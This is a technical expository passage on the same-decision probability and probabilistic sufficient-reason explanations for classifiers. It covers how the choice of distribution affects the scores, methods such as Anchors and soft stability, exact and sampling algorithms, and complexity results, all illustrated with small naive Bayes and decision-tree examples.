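A *logical sufficient reason* is a minimal subset that forces the decision whatever values the free features take. The all-positive instance has two, A alone and B with C, while the mixed instance has only B with C. Shih and colleagues proposed such explanations for Bayesian network classifiers in 2018. Other researchers call them *PI-explanations*, after the prime implicants of logic, or *abductive explanations*. Wang and colleagues treat them as the case in which the SDP is 1.

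The worst-case arithmetic that showed A to be enough works for any naive Bayes classifier. *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2022) uses a classifier that predicts whether a listener is young from which of five radio stations the listener likes. One listener likes stations 1 and 5 and dislikes the other three. The log-odds of "young" for this listener are 9.25, in natural logarithms. Reversing the answer for one station would lower them by the following amounts.

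| Station | Loss in log-odds if the answer were the opposite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.43 |
| 5 | 6.43 |
| 2 | 5.90 |
| 3 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 2.49 |

If stations 3 and 4 are free, the log-odds of 9.25 can fall by at most 5.72. The result is still above zero, so the answers about stations 1, 2 and 5 guarantee the prediction. If station 2 is also free, the log-odds can fall by as much as 11.62, which takes them below zero. The listener's answers about stations 1 and 5 are therefore not a logical sufficient reason, although only one of the eight possible sets of answers about the other stations would change the prediction.

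An SDP of 1 is equivalent to a logical guarantee only if every input has a nonzero probability. Suppose that the input with B positive and A and C negative never occurred. B alone would then have an SDP of 1 for the all-positive instance, even though the classifier's decision on that input would still be no. *Persuasive Contrastive Explanations*, which generalises PI-explanations to Bayesian networks whose variables may have more than two values, disregards impossible combinations on the ground that they make no sense in an explanation. That seems right for records of real patients, but less so when someone might construct an input to fool the classifier.

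The original measure also has a logical special case. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) studies conclusions that remain the most probable whatever values some unobserved variables take. For a two-way decision with T = 0.5, this holds exactly when the original SDP is 1. The paper distinguishes a weak form, which considers the unobserved variables one at a time, from a strong form, which considers them jointly. In the three-feature classifier, the decision is no if we know only that A is negative. Learning that B is positive would not change it, nor would learning that C is positive, but learning both would. Someone who checked B and C separately would conclude that the decision was safe, while the original SDP of 0.837 accounts for the joint case.

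To see how many more features a logical guarantee needs, Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation on the *adult* dataset of census records. They reduced the data to 11 features so that they could find the smallest logical explanations by brute force, and these had 4.3 features on average. Subsets of two features already had an average SDP of 0.95, and single features had 0.88. The SDP varied between people, with a standard deviation of 0.08 for the pairs and 0.19 for the single features, so some pairs fell below 0.95. Still, for many of these predictions, more than half of the features in a logical explanation are needed only for uncommon cases.

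### Other names for the same quantity

Several groups arrived at this probability by relaxing logical explanations, without starting from the SDP. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) define a *δ-relevant set* as a set of features that, when fixed at the instance's values, gives the same prediction with probability at least δ. This probability is the SDP, though they note that others call it the *precision* of the set, and a δ-relevant set is a sufficient subset. Bassan and colleagues call such a set a *δ-sufficient reason*.

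The definitions differ in the distribution behind them. Izza and colleagues assume that the features are independent and that all values of a feature are equally likely. Every completion then has the same probability, and the SDP is just a fraction:

$$\mathrm{SDP}_x(S)=\frac{\text{number of completions with the same decision}}{\text{number of completions}}.$$

Their example is a decision tree with three features. The first two have four possible values each, and the third has two. For the instance they explain, fixing the first and third features leaves four completions, all with the same prediction, and this pair is a logical sufficient reason. Fixing only the third leaves 16 completions, of which 15 have the same prediction. Since 15/16 is 0.9375, a target of 0.93 reduces the explanation from two features to the third alone.

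*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) also fills in each missing yes/no feature as if by a fair coin toss, so the SDP can take only a few values when few features are missing. In the mixed instance, B alone scores 3/4, and A and B together score 1/2.

*Anchors*, a method from the creators of LIME, also reports a precision, but estimates it by running the model on randomly altered versions of the instance. Wang and colleagues regard this estimate as an approximation of the SDP that uses the altered versions in place of the data distribution.

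The precision reported in one paper may therefore not be comparable with the SDP reported in another, even for the same subset and classifier. For the listener's answers about radio stations 1 and 5, the SDP is 7/8, or 0.875, if all answers about the other stations are equally likely. Under the naive Bayes network's own probabilities, it is 0.998, because a listener who likes stations 1 and 5 is almost certainly young, and young listeners rarely like the other three. The pair meets a target of 0.95 only under the second distribution.

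### Enough, but not necessary

In the all-positive instance, A has an SDP of 1, the highest possible score. If A had been negative, the decision would still have been yes, because B and C are enough without A. A high SDP shows that the fixed features are enough, or nearly enough, for the decision, but not that the decision needed them.

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, separates explanations that answer "Why?", such as logical sufficient reasons, from *contrastive explanations*, which answer "Why not?" by naming features whose change would alter the prediction. For the all-positive instance, the smallest such changes are to make A and B negative, or A and C. Each of these pairs must share a feature with every logical sufficient reason, because any reason left untouched would keep the decision at yes. This link holds for every classifier, and we can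 work out all the explanations of one kind from a complete list of the other.

Contrastive explanations also have a probabilistic form. Bassan and colleagues fix all the other features at the instance's values, let the features in question vary, and take the probability that the decision changes. This probability is 1 minus the SDP of the fixed features, so we can calculate it from the table. For the mixed instance, letting B vary while A and C stay fixed changes the decision with probability 1 − 0.437 = 0.563. Letting A vary while B and C stay fixed never changes it. To measure how far a decision depended on one feature, we therefore need the SDP of all the other features. The feature's own SDP is the probability that the decision stays the same when only that feature is fixed. In the all-positive instance, fixing A alone guarantees the yes, but letting A vary while B and C stay fixed never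 changes it.

When the guarantee is absolute, a complete list of sufficient reasons shows which features were necessary. A feature appears in every logical sufficient reason exactly when the other features together would not have been enough to guarantee the prediction. The mixed instance has only one logical sufficient reason, B with C, so both features were necessary.

This inference fails when the target is below 1. At δ = 0.75, C alone is a minimal subset for the mixed instance, so C is a correct explanation by the definition. But if B had been negative, and A and C unchanged, the decision would have been no, even though B is not in the explanation.

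## What the unknown features are assumed to look like

If we fix B alone at positive, the three-feature classifier outputs no only when A and C are both negative. The SDP of B is therefore 1 minus the probability of that case. The classifier does not determine this probability, so the SDP of B could be anything from 0 to 1 until we choose a distribution for A and C. By contrast, a logical sufficient reason, such as a positive A, has an SDP of 1 under every distribution because no values of the other features change the decision. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) accordingly defines an explanation relative to an instance, a classifier and a distribution.

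The scores so far came from the naive Bayes network's own probabilities, conditioned on the fixed features. Other common choices give different scores.

| How we fill in the free features | SDP of a positive B | SDP of a negative A, mixed instance |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely, features independent | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Each feature drawn separately from its own marginal | 0.725 | 0.250 |
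| Free features copied together from a random input | 0.655 | 0.290 |
| Data distribution, given the fixed features | 0.769 | 0.163 |

When all values are equally likely, three of the four completions of B keep the decision. Only one of the four completions of a negative A keeps it, the one where B and C are both positive.

A feature's *marginal* distribution is how often it takes each value overall, whatever the other features are. A is negative in 55% of inputs and C in 50%, so separate draws make both negative with probability 0.275, and B scores 0.725. In the network's data, A and C are both negative in 34.5% of inputs, because they tend to have the same sign. Copying both values from the same random input preserves this correlation and lowers the score to 0.655, but it doesn't account for the fact that a positive B makes positive values of both more likely. The result is further from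 0.769 than the one from separate draws, even though it uses more of the data.

With a target of 0.75, B is a sufficient subset under the uniform and conditional distributions but not under the other two. If the features were independent in the data, the last three rows of the table would be identical.

Researchers often choose an assumption for convenience. Izza and colleagues, who use the method in the first row, note that real input distributions are not readily available. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, draw a complete random input from a chosen distribution and then paste in the fixed values, without conditioning on them. Assuming independence also makes theorems easier to prove. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) shows that if the features of a linear model are independent, a sufficient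 subset is minimal whenever no single feature can be removed without making it insufficient. Without such a result, one would have to check every smaller subset too.

### How Anchors samples

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a prediction with a rule that the instance satisfies, such as "the review contains the words *not* and *bad*". The precision of such a rule R follows the SDP formula, with altered versions of the instance in place of real inputs:

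$$\mathrm{prec}(R)=P_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid R)}\big(\kappa(z)=\kappa(x)\big).$$

Here D(· | R) is the distribution of altered versions z that satisfy the rule. It depends on the kind of input:

- For text, Anchors replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings.
- For tables, it fixes the features in the rule and draws the rest of the row as a whole from validation data, as in the third row of the table above.
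- For images, it divides the picture into patches, keeps those in the rule and covers the rest with another image.

The precision is usually too hard to compute exactly, so Anchors estimates it from samples. It keeps sampling until a confidence interval for the precision lies entirely above or below the target, which was 0.95 in the published examples. This controls the error from limited sampling, but not the error from altered inputs that differ from real ones.

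Ribeiro and colleagues call their distribution for images "quite unrealistic". In one example, an image classifier was still more than 90% confident that it saw a beagle when the patches in the rule appeared underwater or on a human body. Such results are informative about the classifier, but the rule's precision does not measure how often the prediction would hold among real photographs. They list realistic alterations as an open problem and advise against using the image explanations to make comparisons across images.

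The method for tables did better. Ribeiro and colleagues applied its rules to unaltered test rows from three datasets, with three models for each. The average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, close to or above the target in every case. So the shortcut did little harm on average, although some individual rules may have done badly. But on images of handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues found that Anchors explanations fell well short of their target under a model of the data.

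### A feature the model never reads

Suppose a model uses only one feature, X₁, which is a fair coin flip, and outputs yes for heads. A second feature, X₂, equals X₁ 95% of the time. In the instance we want to explain, both are heads.

If we fix X₂ and use the data distribution, X₁ is heads with probability 0.95, so the SDP of X₂ is 0.95. If we treat the features as independent, X₁ is still a fair coin and the SDP is 0.5, the same as with nothing fixed. A feature that the model never uses can therefore look almost sufficient under the data distribution. X₁ alone and X₂ alone are then both smallest subsets that reach a target of 0.9. Picking the feature with the more common value would not break the tie, because each is heads half the time.

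The 0.95 is correct as a measure of information, because someone who knows only X₂ can predict the model's output with 95% accuracy. An auditor needs this kind of number to find out whether a lender's decisions track a protected trait that the lender's model does not use directly.

The explanation is wrong as an account of what the model computes, because changing X₂ would never change the output. An engineer debugging the model, or an applicant who wants a different decision, would learn nothing useful from it.

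The data distribution also makes X₁ look unimportant, although it is the only feature the model uses. We can measure how much the decision depended on X₁ by fixing X₂ and letting X₁ vary. The decision then changes with probability 0.05 under the data distribution and 0.5 under independence. The 0.05 is small because X₂ nearly determines X₁.

A third option is to fill in each unknown feature using information only from its causes. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lets the user choose the distribution and offers this as one choice. It objects that full conditioning keeps correlated features close to their original values and may rule out plausible alternatives. If X₂ is a copy of X₁, X₂ has no influence on X₁, and this option gives X₂ an SDP of 0.5. If X₁ is a copy of X₂, it gives 0.95, because X₂ then affects the decision through X₁. Both values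 seem right, but computing them requires knowing which feature causes which, and the correlation alone does not show that. The paper's version also excludes values near the original one to make sure that the feature changes, so it measures the effect of a change and no longer gives an SDP.

### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to independent sampling is that it tests the model on unrealistic inputs. In the example, X₁ and X₂ would disagree in half of the samples but in only 5% of real inputs. With real records, independent draws can produce a five-year-old with a mortgage. Wang and colleagues point out that training does not guarantee how a model will behave on inputs unlike its training data, and that we may not care how it classifies impossible inputs. They add that adversarial methods can fool explanation tools that rely on altered inputs.

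The SDP can depend heavily on such inputs. Suppose that X₂ always equals X₁, and that one model outputs yes when X₁ is heads, a second when X₂ is heads, and a third only when both are. The models agree on every input that can occur, and under the data distribution the SDP of X₂ is 1 for all three. If X₁ and X₂ are instead sampled as independent fair coins, it is 1 for the second model and 0.5 for the other two. Independent sampling detects a real difference between the models, but that difference never affects a real decision, and the training data could not have favoured one model over another.

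The data distribution suits the SDP's original question of whether the known facts are enough to settle the decision. Independent sampling is better for finding out which features a model uses, provided that its behaviour on unrealistic inputs matters, as it does if the model may later receive inputs in which the old correlations no longer hold.

### Learning the distribution from data

The conditional distribution has to be estimated, and the simplest method is to keep the records that match the fixed features and count how many get the same decision. Bassan and colleagues note that researchers often use a fixed dataset this way because approximating the true distribution accurately is infeasible, and that a dataset can preserve complex dependencies between features. But matching records soon run out as more features are fixed. Ten yes/no features have 1,024 possible combinations, so a dataset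 of 10,000 records has about ten per combination on average and none for many. If the only matching record is the instance itself, the estimated SDP is 1 simply because the instance gets the same decision as itself.

Wang and colleagues instead fit a *probabilistic circuit*, a model that builds a complicated distribution from sums and products of simple ones. A product combines separate groups of features as if they were independent. A sum takes a weighted average of several distributions over the same features, which lets the circuit represent correlations. For example, the distribution of the three-feature classifier's inputs is a sum of two products, one for each class, each with weight 0.5.

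To condition this circuit on a positive B, we multiply each class's weight by the probability of a positive B in that class, which gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the yes class and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the no class. These sum to 0.5, the overall probability of a positive B. To draw a completion, we pick the yes class with probability 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 and the no class otherwise, and then draw A and C from the probabilities for that class. A and C are both negative with probability 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.231, so the SDP is again 1 − 0.231 = 0.769.

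Larger circuits nest many sums and products, but the time to compute the probability of any partial input grows only linearly with the circuit's size. Wang and colleagues could draw 10,000 completions in about a second. With that many samples, the standard error of an SDP near 0.95 is about 0.002.

Errors in the circuit itself can be much larger, and more samples do not reduce them. Wang and colleagues assume that their model of the features is accurate. If it is not, let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and estimated distributions give to any event. The SDP is a conditional probability, so its error can be as large as d divided by the probability of the fixed values:

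$$|\mathrm{SDP}_{\text{estimated}}-\mathrm{SDP}_{\text{true}}|\le\frac{d}{P(x_S)}.$$

With d = 0.01, the error is at most 0.02 if half of all inputs share the fixed values, but it could reach 0.5 if only 2% do. The error can therefore be largest for explanations of unusual instances, whose feature values are rare. When enough held-out records match the fixed values, one safeguard is to compare the estimated SDP with how often those records get the same decision.

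### Revealing features instead of resampling them

Recent work on *stability* avoids choosing a distribution for the missing values. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) hides every feature outside the explanation and requires the prediction to stay the same when any of the instance's other features are revealed. A weaker version requires this only when a few features are revealed, but even that is strict. In an example from *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an image classifier recognises a loggerhead turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but switches to "coral reef" after three more patches of the same photograph are revealed.

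Jin and colleagues therefore propose *soft stability*, which measures how often the prediction survives. Let α be the set of visible features and x ⊙ α the instance with all other features set to zero. The *stability rate* at radius r is

$$\tau_r=P_{\alpha'}\big(\kappa(x\odot\alpha')=\kappa(x\odot\alpha)\big),$$

where α′ is a random choice among all sets that contain α and at most r additional features. The only thing that varies is which features are visible. A revealed feature always has its true value, and a hidden one stays at zero.

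We can apply this to the three-feature classifier by giving each hidden feature a weight of zero. In the mixed instance, with B as the explanation and r = 1, the prediction is yes with B alone, no if we also reveal the negative A, and yes if we reveal C instead, so the stability rate is 2/3. In the all-positive instance, the stability rate is 1 at every radius because all the hidden features support the yes. The SDP of B is the same for both instances, so the stability rate can reflect contrary evidence that a high SDP does not.

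Another difference is that the SDP compares each completion with the decision on the full instance, whereas the stability rate uses the prediction on the masked instance. An explanation can therefore be perfectly stable at a small radius even though the masked prediction differs from the one we wanted to explain.

Masking also involves assumptions. If the coin X₁ is coded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, masking it with 0 is the same as setting it to tails. A photograph with most of its patches blacked out is not a realistic input. Jin and colleagues found that random masking reduced accuracy more gradually for transformer models than for other image classifiers, which they attribute to the transformers having been trained with masking.

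The choice of α′ also matters. The image experiments divide each picture into 196 patches and use the top quarter as the explanation, which leaves 147 hidden. At r = 2, about 99% of the possible sets reveal exactly two extra patches, because there are far more pairs than single patches. A low stability rate at a large radius therefore mostly reflects changes in the prediction after many patches are added.

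About 740 runs of the model are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.05 of its true value with 95% confidence, however many features there are. On image classifiers, Jin and colleagues found that explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from gradient-based methods, and that all of them beat a random selection of patches. On a language model, the differences between methods were less clear.

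## Computing the probability for a given subset

The classifier, the instance, the fixed features and the distribution over the free features determine the SDP. The direct way to compute it is to list every completion, run the classifier on each one and add up the probabilities of those that keep the decision. Each free yes/no feature doubles the number of completions, so twenty features have about a million and thirty have about a billion.

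Chen and colleagues timed this brute-force method on a network called *nav*, whose 20 free features have 1.6 million completions, and it took 643 seconds. At the same speed, it would take more than a week on their *chess* network, which has 30 free features and 1.6 billion completions.

### Branch and bound

*An Exact Algorithm for Computing the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2013) introduced the first exact algorithm that avoids most of this work. The algorithm sets the free features one at a time, so the partial inputs form a tree with the complete inputs at the bottom. At each node, it computes the lowest and highest log-odds that the remaining features could produce. If the lowest reaches the threshold, every input below that node gets a yes, and the algorithm adds the whole branch's probability to the total. If the highest falls short, it discards the branch. Otherwise,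 it sets another feature.

For the three-feature classifier with nothing fixed, the search goes as follows.

| Features set so far | Log-odds so far | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −4.61 | 5.44 | set A |
| A positive | 3.00 | 0.56 | 5.44 | add 0.45 |
| A negative | −2.17 | −4.61 | 0.27 | set B |
| A negative, B positive | −0.95 | −2.17 | 0.27 | set C |
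| A negative, B and C positive | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | add 0.0895 |
| A negative, B positive, C negative | −2.17 | −2.17 | −2.17 | discard |
| A and B negative | −3.39 | −4.61 | −2.17 | discard |

Since a positive A guarantees a yes, the algorithm can add 0.45, the probability that A is positive, without looking at B or C. It visits 7 of the tree's 15 nodes, and the answer is 0.45 + 0.0895 = 0.5395.

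If some features are fixed, the search starts from their weights, and we divide its result by the probability of the fixed values. With A fixed at negative, as in the mixed instance, the search starts at the third row and gives 0.0895. Dividing by 0.55 gives the SDP of 0.163 from the earlier table.

The order of the features and the threshold both affect how much of the tree the algorithm can skip. Chen and colleagues start with the feature whose highest and lowest weights are furthest apart, which here is A. If we left A until last, the search would visit 13 nodes. At T = 0.99, the log-odds threshold is 6.63, which no input can reach, so the search can stop at the first node.

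### Networks with correlated features

These bounds rely on adding one weight per feature, which is valid only if the features are independent within each class. In a general Bayesian network they often are not, so Chen and colleagues sort the free features into groups that are independent of one another given the class and the observations. They then treat each group as a single feature with many values.

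To find the groups, the algorithm deletes the arrows that leave the class and the observed variables, and removes variables that don't affect the result. Free features that are still connected form a group. In one example from the paper, six features fall into groups of three, one and two. If all six are yes/no features, the search tree has three levels, with 8, 2 and 4 branches per node respectively, instead of six levels with two branches per node. Both trees cover the same 64 complete inputs, but with fewer levels the algorithm has fewer chances to skip a branch.

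The algorithm also needs the highest and lowest weight of each group, which it computes with a standard inference method that eliminates variables one by one. The amount of computation can grow exponentially with how densely the variables are connected. In the worst case, the search still visits every completion.

Chen and colleagues compared the algorithm with brute force and with an approximate method from 2012, which gives only a bound on the SDP, sometimes a weak one. They tested each network at 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 and reported the slowest run. These are six of their nine networks.

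| Network | Free features | Completions | Brute force (s) | Approximate method (s) | Branch and bound (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| emdec6g | 8 | 256 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| ttt | 9 | 19,683 | 6.2 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| voting | 16 | 65,536 | 21.4 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| nav | 20 | 1,572,864 | 643 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| fire | 24 | 16,777,216 | over 20 minutes | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| chess | 30 | 1,610,612,736 | over 20 minutes | out of memory | 15.5 |

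The number of completions poorly predicts the algorithm's running time. *Nav* has 24 times as many completions as *voting* but took only slightly longer. *Nav*, *voting* and *chess* are all naive Bayes networks, so each feature forms its own group and the search has as many levels as possible.

To test what affects the running time, Chen and colleagues generated networks of 100 variables, 25 of them free. The search solved more than 70% of these problems within two hours, while brute force solved none. It was faster on networks with more groups and when the threshold was further from the current probability of the hypothesis. The search therefore tends to be slowest for decisions close to the threshold, which people have most reason to check because decisions far from it are usually safe.

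### Why the exact value can be hard to compute

Choi, Xue and Darwiche proved in 2012 that deciding whether the SDP in a Bayesian network exceeds a given number is *PP^PP-complete*. The term comes from complexity theory, which sorts yes/no questions by how the work needed to answer them grows with the size of the input.

*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) explains the classes through questions about a logical circuit. A typical NP question is whether any input makes the circuit output 1, and a typical PP question is whether most inputs do. For PP^PP, we split the input variables into two sets, Y and Z, and ask whether, for most settings of Y, most settings of Z make the circuit output 1.

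The SDP has the same nested structure. The outer sum runs over the possible combinations of values of the free features. For each combination, we have to check whether the probability of the hypothesis reaches the threshold, and computing that probability requires a sum over all the other unknown variables in the network. In the two-sensor example, for each row of the table, we had to average over the two quantities that the sensors measure before we could add up the rows.

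A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently. A fast algorithm for the SDP would therefore yield one for every problem in PP^PP, which includes all of NP and PP. The superscript stands for an *oracle*, which *Finding dissimilar explanations in Bayesian networks* (2018) describes as a "magic sub-routine" that answers a question in one step. Even if an oracle supplied the inner probabilities, the outer count would still have to be computed.

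Switching to another measure does not necessarily make the computation easier. Chen and colleagues prove that computing the value of information for a set of observations is also PP^PP-complete for a wide range of reward functions, including entropy and utility.

In most uses of the SDP for explanation, a separate classifier makes the decision. The inner sum then disappears, because running the classifier on a complete input is quick, but the outer count can still be hard. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) treats this count as a separate problem, Count-Completions, in which the goal is to compute the fraction of completions that preserve the prediction. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* notes that computing this fraction exactly for a linear model, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical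 formula.

### A proof for naive Bayes

The inner step is also easy for a naive Bayes classifier, since we only have to add up the weights. But Chen and colleagues prove that computing the classifier's SDP is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Their proof uses number partition, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of positive integers c₁, …, cₙ can be split into two groups with equal sums.

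Build a naive Bayes classifier with one yes/no feature for each integer, and give both classes probability 0.5. Choose the feature probabilities so that feature i has weight cᵢ when positive and −cᵢ when negative:

$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{yes})=\frac{2^{c_i}}{2^{c_i}+1},\qquad P(\text{positive}\mid\text{no})=\frac{1}{2^{c_i}+1}.$$

Every input now splits the integers into two groups, with those whose feature is positive in the first and the rest in the second. The log-odds of the yes class are the sum of the first group minus the sum of the second, so they are 0 exactly when the two sums are equal.

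With T = 2/3, the log-odds threshold is 1. The log-odds are always whole numbers, so the classifier outputs yes when the first group has the larger sum and no otherwise.

Now reverse every feature of an input. The two groups swap places and the log-odds change sign. The probability of the input stays the same, because the classes are equally likely and the feature probabilities are symmetric. Inputs with positive log-odds therefore have the same total probability as inputs with negative log-odds. If q is the total probability of the inputs that describe an equal split, then

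$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1-q}{2}.$$

Before we observe any features, the yes class has probability 0.5, which is below 2/3, so the decision is no. It stays no with probability

$$\mathrm{SDP}=1-\frac{1-q}{2}=\frac{1+q}{2}.$$

Every input has a nonzero probability, so q is above 0 exactly when an equal split exists. If one exists, the SDP is above 1/2, and otherwise it equals 1/2. Chen and colleagues write this last step in terms of the probability of a yes, which is below 1/2 exactly when an equal split exists. Anyone who could compute the SDP quickly could therefore solve number partition quickly.

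For the integers 1, 2 and 3, the equal split puts 1 and 2 in one group and 3 in the other. Two inputs describe it, since either group can come first, and each has probability 8/135. So q = 16/135 and the SDP is 0.559. If we replace 3 with 5, no equal split exists and the SDP is exactly 0.5.

### Cases where counting is easy

Number partition is hard only when the integers are very large. When they are small, many splits have the same sum, so we can keep track of the sums instead of the splits. Izza and Marques-Silva use this idea to count the completions that keep a naive Bayes classifier's decision, assuming all values are equally likely.

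The method goes through the free features one at a time and records how many partial completions give each running total. In the three-feature classifier, "B positive, C negative" and "B negative, C positive" both add 0 to the log-odds, so a single entry covers both. Suppose 30 features have weights between −10 and 10, rounded to two decimal places. The total then lies between −300 and 300, so there are at most 60,001 possible totals, compared with about a billion completions. Rounding can put a completion on the wrong side of the threshold, but only if its log-odds are very close to the threshold.

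To use the network's own probabilities instead of equal ones, we can keep one table of totals for each class, with probabilities in place of counts. This works because the features are independent within a class.

Decision trees are easier still. A decision tree tests one feature at each node and gives its prediction at the end of the path, and every input follows exactly one path. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, count the completions on each path by multiplying one number per feature:

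- A fixed feature contributes 1 if its value is compatible with the path and 0 if it is not.
- A free feature contributes the number of its values that the path allows, which is all of them if the path does not test it.

The SDP is the sum over the paths with the same prediction as the instance, divided by the sum over all paths. In the earlier tree with an SDP of 15/16, the instance's path allows three values for each of the two free features, so it has 3 × 3 = 9 completions. Two other paths with the same prediction have three completions each, and one path with the opposite prediction has one. The SDP is therefore (9 + 3 + 3)/16.

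This takes time proportional to the number of paths times the number of features. If the features are independent but their values are not equally likely, we multiply probabilities instead of counts. For example, the branch-and-bound search above amounts to a small decision tree for the three-feature classifier, with two paths that lead to yes. If we draw each feature independently from its marginal, the SDP with no features fixed is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5395 under the network's distribution.

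Finding the best subset can be hard even when a single subset can be scored quickly, and finding a smallest sufficient subset is hard even for decision trees.

### Compiling a network into a circuit

Another approach does most of the computation in advance by turning the problem into a logical circuit that makes it easy to count inputs. We can write the three-feature classifier's rule as "A, or else not A and B and C". To count the inputs that satisfy it, we multiply at each "and" and add at each "or". The first part leaves B and C free, so it covers 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 inputs. The second part covers one input, so the total is 5 out of 8.

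According to Darwiche, this is valid when parts joined by an "and" share no variables and parts joined by an "or" are never true together. The shorter rule "A, or B and C" breaks the second condition. Adding the counts for its two parts would give 4 + 2 = 6, which counts the all-positive input twice.

The same circuit can add up probabilities. For the yes class, it gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.898, and for the no class, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.181. The SDP is their average, 0.5395.

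This small circuit already contains the classifier's decisions, which we would not normally have for a large network. Umut Oztok, Arthur Choi and Darwiche showed in 2016 how to compute the SDP from a circuit that represents the network itself, and Choi and colleagues extended the method to the expected SDP in 2017. The circuit has to handle the free features before all the other variables. At each point where the free features have their values, the algorithm computes the probability of those values together with the observations, and the same probability with the hypothesis included. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of the hypothesis given those values and the observations. If this is on the same side of the threshold as it was without the free features, the algorithm keeps the first probability, and otherwise it replaces it with 0. It then adds up the results and divides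 the sum by the probability of the observations.

The running time is linear in the size of the circuit, which is consistent with the hardness result because the circuit may be exponentially large. *Efficient Knowledge Compilation Beyond Weighted Model Counting* points out that a circuit whose order must put the free features first may be exponentially larger than one without this requirement. Compilation is most attractive when we can reuse one circuit many times, for example with new observations or thresholds.

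In *Encoding Probabilistic Graphical Models into Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2022), Hsieh and Jiang compared their own method with branch and bound and with compilation. Their method expresses the SDP as a logical formula with random variables and passes it to an adapted general-purpose solver. They gave each method an hour and 16 GB of memory per problem.

| Set of networks | Problems | Solved by branch and bound | Solved by compilation | Solved by the formula method |
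|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQMR | 480 | 452 | 460 | 480 |
| Grid | 1,800 | 623 | 1,408 | 1,549 |
| UAI06 | 312 | 187 | 127 | 128 |

The branch-and-bound results include a preprocessing step that removes irrelevant parts of the network. Without this step, branch and bound solved only 280 of the DQMR problems. Even with it, branch and bound solved only 16 of the 450 problems on Grid networks with 30 free features, while each of the other methods solved about 345. But it solved 104 UAI06 problems that no other method solved. All the problems used a threshold of 0.2. The threshold affects the running time of branch and bound but not the time to compile a circuit, so the methods might rank differently at other thresholds.

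### Estimating the probability by sampling

If an approximate answer is enough, we can draw random completions from the conditional distribution and count how often the decision stays the same. With N independent samples and a true SDP of s, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}\le\frac{1}{2\sqrt{N}}.$$

For 10,000 samples, this is at most 0.005. The formula does not depend on the number of free features, so the bound is the same whether there are a thousand completions or a billion.

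*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* uses a stricter guarantee, Hoeffding's inequality. To be within t of the true value with probability at least 1 − γ, it is enough to draw

$$N=\frac{1}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

samples. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, that is about 18,400. Each further decimal place multiplies the number by 100.

This is compatible with the hardness results, which concern extremely precise answers. With d features, the hard task is to compute the probability to within about 2^−d. The number-partition proof depends on whether the SDP is exactly 1/2 or slightly more. If ten integers add up to 100, each input that describes an equal split has a probability below 2^−50 (about 10^−15). There are at most 1,024 inputs, so the SDP could exceed 1/2 by at most about 5 × 10^−13. Detecting that difference by sampling would take more than 10^24 samples.

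An explanation seldom needs such precision. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* gives the example of a bank customer who wants to know why they were refused a loan. The customer would hardly care whether the explanation holds for 95% of similar applicants or 94.9997%.

Sampling is less suitable when the SDP is very close to the target probability δ. If the target is 0.95 and the true value is 0.951, we need about 190,000 samples to make the difference twice the standard error. Sampling also cannot prove that a subset is a logical sufficient reason. If the decision stays the same in all of 10,000 samples, we can be 95% confident that the SDP is above 0.9997, but a rare completion could still change the decision.

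Sampling also has to be fast, and its speed depends on the distribution. If the features are independent, or come from a naive Bayes network or a probabilistic circuit, we can draw directly from the conditional distribution. In a general Bayesian network, we can easily draw a complete input by sampling parents before their children, but the draw may not match the fixed values. We could discard the draws that don't match, but if only one input in 1,000 has the fixed values, getting 10,000 usable samples takes about ten million draws.

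For the original measure, sampling replaces only the outer sum. We still have to compute the probability of the hypothesis for each sample, which can be slow in a densely connected network. If the decision is yes, we can fall back on the lower bound that the posterior gives for the SDP, which takes only one such computation.

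## Finding a small subset that reaches the target

Even if we can compute the SDP of any subset, we still have to decide which subsets to try. A model with 50 features has about 2.4 million subsets of at most five features, few enough for a fast method to check one by one, but a model with 500 features has about 260 billion.

### Dropping one feature at a time

One shortcut is to start from the full instance, whose SDP is always 1, and drop features one at a time, keeping the SDP at or above the target δ. We stop when no single feature can be dropped. For 50 features, this takes at most 1,275 SDP computations.

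Izza and colleagues call the result *locally minimal*, meaning that it is sufficient but becomes insufficient if we drop any one feature. A minimal subset must also become insufficient if we drop several features at once, so every minimal subset, including every smallest one, is locally minimal.

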